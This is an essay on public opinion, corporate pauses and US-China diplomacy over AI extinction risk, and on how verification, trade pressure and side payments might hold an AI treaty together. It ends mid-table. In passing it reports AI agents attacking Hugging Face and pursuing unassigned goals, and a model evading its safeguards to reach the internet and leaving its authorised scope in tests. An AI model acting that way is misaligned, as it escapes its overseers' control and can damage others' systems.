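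Unlike a smoker, who can respond to a health warning by quitting, a voter can't stop an AI race alone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning people about AI extinction may be a poor way to mobilise them, partly because people avoid reminders of death. It found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased public interest in AI regulation. The paper predates the incidents and resignations of 2026, which brought the subject much more attention.

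Climate research provides better evidence on collective threats. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased online sharing of climate information the most, but they reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting. Fear may be better at getting people to spread a warning than at getting them to make sacrifices.

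Most voters would have to do less for an AI agreement than for climate policy. They would have to vote for it and tolerate its economic effects, but not change how they heat their homes or travel. The research on personal risks suggests that fear would be more likely to lead to action if a campaign gave voters a specific treaty to support.

### Stop, slow down or regulate

American support for halting AI development depends heavily on what other options surveys offer. Some of the highest figures come from publications by organisations that favour restrictions, such as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Common Dreams reports another high figure from the progressive group Data for Progress.

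| Poll | Americans asked | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause until guardrails exist, and a ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
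| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | A pause to reduce risks, rather than continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | A stop until safety can be evaluated, chosen from four options | 30% |

Quinnipiac also offered respondents the option to slow down, which 47 per cent chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both. Those answers are consistent if respondents wanted a pause followed by slow development, but some may have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

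Europeans also seem to prefer regulating AI to banning it, according to a nine-country survey described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

Support for a national pause also may not extend to a treaty, which might bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Americans don't oppose all foreign involvement, though. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they ranked international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how advanced AI develops, and AI companies fourth.

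### Support at a price

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But many respondents would not consider slower development a sacrifice. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published a week later, found that 64 per cent of Americans said development was too fast and only 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times.

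Losing its lead would be a more painful sacrifice for the front-runner. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development in order to stay ahead of countries like China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being first. But that question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal even to people who want to beat China. Neither question specified that being careful would mean losing the race. CBS News found that most Americans thought their country must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted to slow it down.

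Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind for the sake of safety. In France, people preferred a pause to continued development by 48 to 33 per cent, but accepted falling behind by a much narrower margin, 43 to 40 per cent. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would accept falling behind. Nearly half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said that the United States should not let others overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*).

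Britain, Canada and France are already behind in AI, so their citizens would give up less than Americans. The question is also about restraint that other countries might not match, whereas a treaty is supposed to ensure that they do. Americans might support mutual restraint much more strongly than falling behind. In the 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23 per cent wanted it to build one as fast as possible.

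Experiments that vary the cost of an AI treaty, or whether a rival complies, are hard to find, but researchers have run them for climate treaties. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compare hypothetical agreements. Support fell as costs rose, and increased when more countries took part and when violators faced a small penalty. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little public support in 26 countries for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. People may be less willing to have their country restrict AI alone, since that could risk military defeat in a way that cutting emissions alone does not.

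### Are the warnings self-serving?

Some of the most prominent warnings come from companies that sell AI. Calling a product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and strict rules might keep smaller competitors out of the market. Clubic reports that the French AI company Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting safety incidents to promote such rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. *Don’t believe the doomers* (Clark and Haeck, 2026) reports that European technology leaders say the fear of extinction masks what is really a cybersecurity problem.

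The critics have interests too, since Mistral competes with the companies it accuses. A warning can also be true even if the speaker's motive is suspicious. Warnings are more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make them, as when a researcher resigns, than when the head of a leading company calls for a slowdown that might preserve the company's lead. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of large American AI companies called for international coordination and a slowdown, even though many of them presumably own shares that could lose value.

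So far the public tends to think the warnings are sincere. When Public First asked whether AI company employees really believe that AI will "kill us all" or are marketing their products, more people chose sincerity in all six countries surveyed, by 49 to 25 per cent in France. But 34 per cent of French people aged 25 to 34 suspected marketing, and Trump voters were more suspicious than Kamala Harris voters.

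Americans can believe the danger is real without trusting AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and about the same share were concerned about human survival. Distrust could even increase support for an agreement, because people who distrust these leaders have little reason to let them decide what is safe.

Repeated warnings could still become less persuasive if years pass without a catastrophe. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that people's fear of AI had outpaced their experience with it, and that their experience would catch up. In every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. But young Americans don't fit his explanation well. Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 64 to use AI monthly. Yet the share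 of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

### From worried voters to worried leaders

Roussel and colleagues cite growing public concern as a sign that a stable pause may be closer than people assume. But their model depends on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be, and most of these polls measure how likely people think one is or how much it worries them. A voter could be very worried about AI and still think defeat by China would be worse.

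Public alarm has at least made leaders discuss the danger. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. Leaders would probably accept a costly agreement only if voters would punish them for refusing. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party would handle it better. Voters who want a pause therefore have no obvious party to switch to. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

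Xi Jinping doesn't face competitive elections, so public alarm would put less direct pressure on him than on an American president. If voters in the United States were frightened but the Chinese public was not, Xi might be able to demand better terms from a president who urgently needed a deal.

Public support would also have to last. Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac published their polls in September 2026, when warnings of extinction were constantly in the news. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, and by the end many voters would not remember why it began.

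## How have governments and AI companies acted on the warnings so far?

Governments and AI companies have heard prominent warnings of extinction since at least 2023, some of them from the heads of AI companies. Their response only partly tests whether the danger motivates restraint, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet had to accept or refuse a finished treaty, and because some leaders don't believe the warnings. Each step can still be judged by what those who took it gave up, whether it was binding, and whether they took it because of extinction or a nearer danger.

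### 2023 to 2025: large warnings, small commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competitor, xAI, within months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, the laboratories' failure to announce a pause in 2023 is poor evidence of what companies do once they think extra time would help.

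In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit the signatories to any specific action.

Governments used weaker language than the warnings did. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It committed them to little beyond further talks and research. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Keeping that promise could have been expensive, but it was voluntary and the companies would set the thresholds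 themselves. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 legally require developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Complying takes money and staff time, but the laws don't limit how fast a company that complies can build more capable models.

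The call of October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence asked for a real sacrifice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

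Under the new policy, Anthropic will not promise to stop alone, much like a state in a coordination game, even though its founders took catastrophic risk unusually seriously. The change is also a reason to be wary of voluntary pledges in general, because the company made it before the original pledge ever required a pause.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised some of those who had warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He was not calling for a slowdown then, but by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

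### OpenAI stops some of its training

Between those two essays, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and AI company employees called for a slowdown in a July letter. In August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI began a larger pause in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models and later said this had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Late that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described how OpenAI had also given up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had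 not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests.

No law required any of this, and a company that delays a model loses sales. But OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to act, since a model that ignores its instructions could break into a customer's systems and the customer could sue. Airlines also lose revenue when they ground faulty aircraft, so giving up revenue for safety doesn't by itself show that a company fears human extinction.

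The pauses also depended entirely on OpenAI's own judgment. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them.

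### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. First, AI was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become much faster since about the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI improved.

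He proposed three steps, and his willingness to act alone shrank as they became more demanding:

- **Outside evaluators** would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
- **Companies in democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This needed the rest of the industry, and in some cases help from governments.
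- **Democratic governments** would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Musk also expressed support, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia would lose chip orders in a slowdown.

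Competition law may prevent AI companies from slowing down together even if they want to, because a deal between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Some of the companies' inaction may therefore be due to competition law more than to a lack of fear.

Later in September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council, but the briefing didn't require its members to do anything. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord to "self-police" AI development (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and a company can comply with it without slowing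 down.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic went further by postponing the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also began an experimental 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, Anthropic will not use the new model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work.

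Amodei said no security incident had led to the delay, so the delay is better evidence of concern about future dangers than OpenAI's pauses are. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security lowers the risk that someone steals a dangerous model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

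Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" and said that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to his proposals. Six weeks is about 23 per cent of a six-month lead and 12 per cent of a 12-month one. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects that will make up some of the time.

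Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and they rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. A broker recommended the shares that day and they joined a major index, so the rise can't show that investors liked the news, but it does suggest that few expected a heavy loss. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown could even suit the laboratories, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors would more easily see how the companies could make a profit. But Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that September's promises had unsettled some businesses that rely on the two companies.

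The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone is a better sign of how rivalry affects restraint. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on much more capable models, four to six times as long as the one his company adopted, so he would accept much more restraint if his competitors had to accept it too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

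However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The most prominent executive calling for a slowdown is therefore still far from supporting a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

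OpenAI published its own essay the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise in stages as their safeguards improved. They wanted common standards so that a careful company would not lose to a reckless one. But according to UA.News, they did not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They proposed measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

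Critics attacked Anthropic for opposing reasons. The founder of an AI video company repeated the charge that strict rules would shut out smaller competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while asking the industry to be careful, which encourages others to race.

Meanwhile, Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. If a competitor gains ground during Anthropic's six-week delay, Anthropic will find it harder to justify a second one.

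### What Washington says, and what it has agreed to

President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings in mid-September as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued that rushing rules into law would make the United States lose the race with China and so endanger every American. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government considers AI risky, but that its main concern with China is technological competition.

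This position can be rational if China will keep going whatever the United States does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November, when he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But if each government uses the other's expected behaviour as its reason to continue, neither finds out whether the other would have stopped.

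Less than two weeks after his "sick conspiracy" remark, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI. He still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These positions are compatible because an alert about a dangerous incident helps the United States even if it intends to win the race, and giving one doesn't slow any American company.

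### What Beijing says, and what it has offered

Xi has sounded more worried than Trump. He warned in June 2026 that humans could lose control of AI, and a month later he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. Yi Zeng, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction was growing by the day.

But China's government has also rejected calls to slow down. Wang told CBS News that it sees the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion. He wanted to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that democracies would have room to slow down, and he supports controls on chip exports to China. Under such a plan, China would remain behind and the United States would decide how quickly frontier AI advanced. China's Foreign Ministry replied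 that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI.

Like most Western warnings, Xi's have involved little sacrifice, since he has not offered to slow Chinese development. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks proposing a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach the Chinese government and companies, but she sees many smaller things the two countries could work on together.

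### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails. China said afterwards that the two governments had agreed to talk about AI, but the White House did not confirm any new dialogue. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing.

September's meeting in Washington produced a written commitment. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, and the statements agree on the dialogue, the incident channel and a further exchange by November. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

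The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, within that deadline, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on this trip.

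After this summit, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It goes beyond the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Both sides probably give up little by agreeing to it, since few generals want a machine to start a major operation without them.

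The United States acted much more forcefully the same week, announcing a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on the day of the summit. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The rule is binding, it may well slow AI development in China, and American chipmakers lose some sales. But its purpose is to keep the United States ahead, and it mostly restrains China.

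### Was it fear of extinction?

| Date | Step | Cost to those who took it | Binding? | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | None | No | Extinction |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Very little | No | Serious or catastrophic harm |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Reports and assessments by companies | Yes | Catastrophic risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | None, and it avoids a future cost | No | Competition |
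| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training | Delayed models | No | Security incidents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | No | Failed safety tests |
| September 2026 | US-China channel and dialogue | Some secrecy | No | Shared risks and misunderstandings |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No | Security and alignment |

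The step that mentioned extinction most explicitly required no sacrifice, while the companies that gave something up in 2026 mostly cited more immediate dangers. This supports the view that security incidents have motivated people more than the risk of extinction has. Companies have good reason to react this way, because OpenAI has to answer for its own model's break-in, whereas everyone would share the loss from a catastrophe, including competitors who did nothing to prevent it.

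The two dangers are hard to separate, though. An agent that evades its safeguards and reaches the internet has done a small part of what Scher and colleagues fear from superintelligence. Such an incident would especially alarm a researcher who already feared extinction, and it might lead an executive who didn't to start fearing it. Amodei's arguments also begin with AI that builds its successors, which hasn't harmed anyone yet.

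Sceptics can reasonably say that governments have taken only steps that require little sacrifice. The US and Chinese governments have both rejected a slowdown, and neither has given up any AI capability it wanted. That criticism is too harsh for OpenAI and Anthropic, which lost time they could have spent on better models. But they lost only weeks or months, did so voluntarily, and can resume that work whenever they like.

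Roussel and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading, in which concern is growing and restraint may follow. In their model, two equal rivals keep racing until their fear of catastrophe is high enough for a mutual pause to hold, so fear could grow for years without visible effect and then suddenly change their behavior. But while the race continues, outside observers can't tell whether fear will ever reach that level.

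The change in Amodei's views between January and November fits the hopeful reading, as does the move from promises about testing to an actual delay. That reading does not fit well with Anthropic's decision in February or with Trump's rejection of global regulation in November, which came after months of alarm about AI.

The next evidence should come soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security is good enough to start training, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if it isn't. An extension would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did, especially if Google and others keep releasing models in the meantime.

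## What could hold members to an agreement besides fear?

A government that fears extinction can still have good reason to race if it thinks its rival is racing. Other incentives could persuade it to join an AI agreement or comply with one, but most work only if members can find out what the others are doing.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Verification, in which members check each other's compliance, can give them that confidence.

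Verification mainly discourages cheating, but it can also affect whether states join. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. States accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government that believed superintelligence was possible could not assume the same about secret violations of an AI agreement.

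Fast detection also helps. In a repeated game, a threat to resume the race deters cheating only if other countries notice it in time. Harack and colleagues explain that quick detection and response have the same effect as more frequent rounds, so even fairly impatient governments can cooperate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks for inspectors: finding the chips, making sure that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. Some of this is easier than the rest:

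- **Chips** are specialised and expensive, and few companies make them. Scher and colleagues would look for existing ones through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.
- **Data centres** are hard to hide when they are large. Satellites can photograph them, and governments can look for unusual power use, but neither method reveals what the chips are computing.
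- **Training runs** need closer monitoring. Devices on a data centre's network could produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify data without revealing them. The inspected state would later submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. The strings would prove that the data were genuine, a program would check them against the rules, and the inspectors would see only the result.
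- **Model tests** could take place in the same neutral data centre. The inspectors could keep their questions secret, so that the other state couldn't train its model to pass.

Harack and colleagues estimate how well members could verify different kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
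| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install devices outside the chips within several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years. Some of the technology already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a recent trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran agreed code on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it would be unwise to rely on it against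 a determined effort by the United States or China, the two countries that most need to check on each other.

A government could also claim to have lost some of its chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest chips that need an operating licence, so that missing ones could be shut off. To catch factories that secretly rig the controls, inspectors could closely examine one in every thousand finished devices, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 rigged ones.

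Verification is most useful to the side that is more afraid of being cheated, but it also reduces secrecy, which does the most harm to the side with more to hide.

### The gain from breaking an agreement first

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep an agreement. They assume the agreement preserves the balance of power and avoids the major risks. If one state breaks it, the race starts again and that state becomes more likely to win, but both now face a chance of catastrophe. Each state therefore keeps the agreement if the gain from breaking it first is smaller than the loss from the added risk.

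They find that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to make states join and comply. This assumes that states value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. A rough calculation gives almost the same answer. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe both 0. Without the danger, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so it stops being worthwhile above a catastrophe risk of about 11 per cent. If extinction is worse than defeat and counts as −1, a risk of about 6 per cent is enough.

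The result depends heavily on the head start. If breaking the agreement first gave a 90 per cent chance of winning, and catastrophe were again worth 0, the risk would have to exceed 26 per cent.

Good verification might seem to encourage sudden defection. If inspectors only report what chips are doing, a government can expel them and start a forbidden training run the same day, and it may know from earlier inspections how unprepared its rival is. Chips that automatically block forbidden work would make this harder.

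Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one state broke a reporting agreement, the other would notice at once and could resume its own work just as quickly, so the first would gain little. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly bypassed the controls could use all of its chips while its rival was still trying to unlock its own. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breakthrough so fast that a few hours' head start would be decisive, a scenario they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

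This answer protects each side from losing to a cheater, but it doesn't keep the world safe once someone has cheated. Both states would be racing again and might rush to use dangerous methods the agreement had banned.

### Chips, magnets and second place

Trade pressure could make refusing an agreement less attractive. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious target is the supply of advanced chips, which American export controls already restrict. If China expected to fall much further behind without a deal, it might accept one it would otherwise reject.

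An American offer to ease chip restrictions would mainly give China a reason to join an agreement, though the United States could also restore the restrictions if China cheated. This approach favours the front-runner, and it works only if the front-runner will ease its restrictions in return for an agreement. The American chip rule of November 2026 doesn't meet that condition, because Washington has not publicly offered to lift it in exchange for a joint slowdown. Some Americans may see no need for such an offer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity can preserve the American lead.

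China has reasons to resist a slowdown. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, it seems to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would hold it back just as these advantages were growing. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) adds that Beijing did not want the chips the Trump administration had agreed to sell it. If so, threatening to withhold them would give the United States less leverage.

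China can also apply pressure. It has about 85 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining capacity and makes 90 per cent of the permanent magnets that contain rare earths, according to RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*. Weapons and AI hardware depend on these materials. When China restricted exports in the autumn of 2025, the United States had to delay a major expansion of its export controls as part of a one-year truce, The Wire China (2025) reports. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) thinks China's retaliation against American tariffs may have increased its leverage. The new licensing rules forced some European factories to stop production, and may have been a deliberate warning not to join in American trade measures.

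Mutual dependence could help hold an agreement together, because China and the United States could each withhold something the other needs if the other cheated. But both are trying to reduce their dependence. China could develop better chips and the United States could open new mines, so the incentive to comply would probably weaken over a halt that lasted decades.

A deal could also give China better terms than permanent second place. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee. In one, the front-runner keeps advancing but promises not to develop weapons that would threaten other states. In the other, members preserve the balance of power. A state that is behind has good reason to distrust the first, because it may be too weak to object by the time someone invents a weapon the promise doesn't cover. The second would require the front-runner to give up much of what it hoped to gain from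 its lead.

### Who would pay whom?

A side payment can persuade a state to join and encourage compliance if it stops when the state cheats. Who should provide it depends on how the agreement affects the leading state's advantage in AI. The leading state has more to offer under a slowdown that preserves its advantage, but under a long halt, the state that is behind might have to compensate the leader with minerals, market access or military concessions. Both might compensate states without advanced AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

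In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a payment from the winner to the other side can make a laggard more willing to keep a mutual pause. Without the payment, a laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning keeps the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold falls to 0.9 times if whoever wins after a mutual pause gives a fifth of the gains to the other side, and a state that cheats neither pays nor receives anything.

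Suppose both governments put that value at 2. The laggard would then cheat unless it was promised the payment. If it complies, the front-runner's expected payoff is 0.73, compared with 0.51 if the laggard raced alone. The front-runner therefore gains by promising the payment, although it would itself be tempted to cheat if it put the probability of catastrophe below about 0.7. These figures come from adding a side payment to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, which don't include one.

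The calculation assumes that the winner pays, but a state that controlled superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to force it to. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, argue that governments and companies are more likely to agree to share gains, and to keep that promise, if they commit before the gains exist. They cite the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating profits above a certain level, such as 1 per cent of world economic output. An early promise makes sense because nobody yet knows who will have to pay, but the eventual winner could still break it.

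Rewards would be more convincing if they were delivered in stages for as long as both sides complied. But the most attractive reward, access to advanced chips, would also help the recipient catch up if the agreement collapsed.

Members could also share control instead of money. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept new rules only if all or most members have signed them, so the front-runner could not quietly remove the laggard's rights. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would allow some very risky AI only in a joint international laboratory. A laggard with its own staff there would not have to wait for a rival to share the results. Pooling resources is also the easiest kind of agreement to verify, according to Harack and colleagues, but the front-runner would have to share what it knows.

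### When heavier penalties drive members away

A heavier penalty makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes joining riskier if inspectors sometimes accuse honest members. Suppose a member gains 10 by joining and complying, and would gain another 20 by cheating secretly. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter cheating and the largest that an honest state would risk by joining. The numbers are illustrative.

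| Cheats punished | Honest members punished | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
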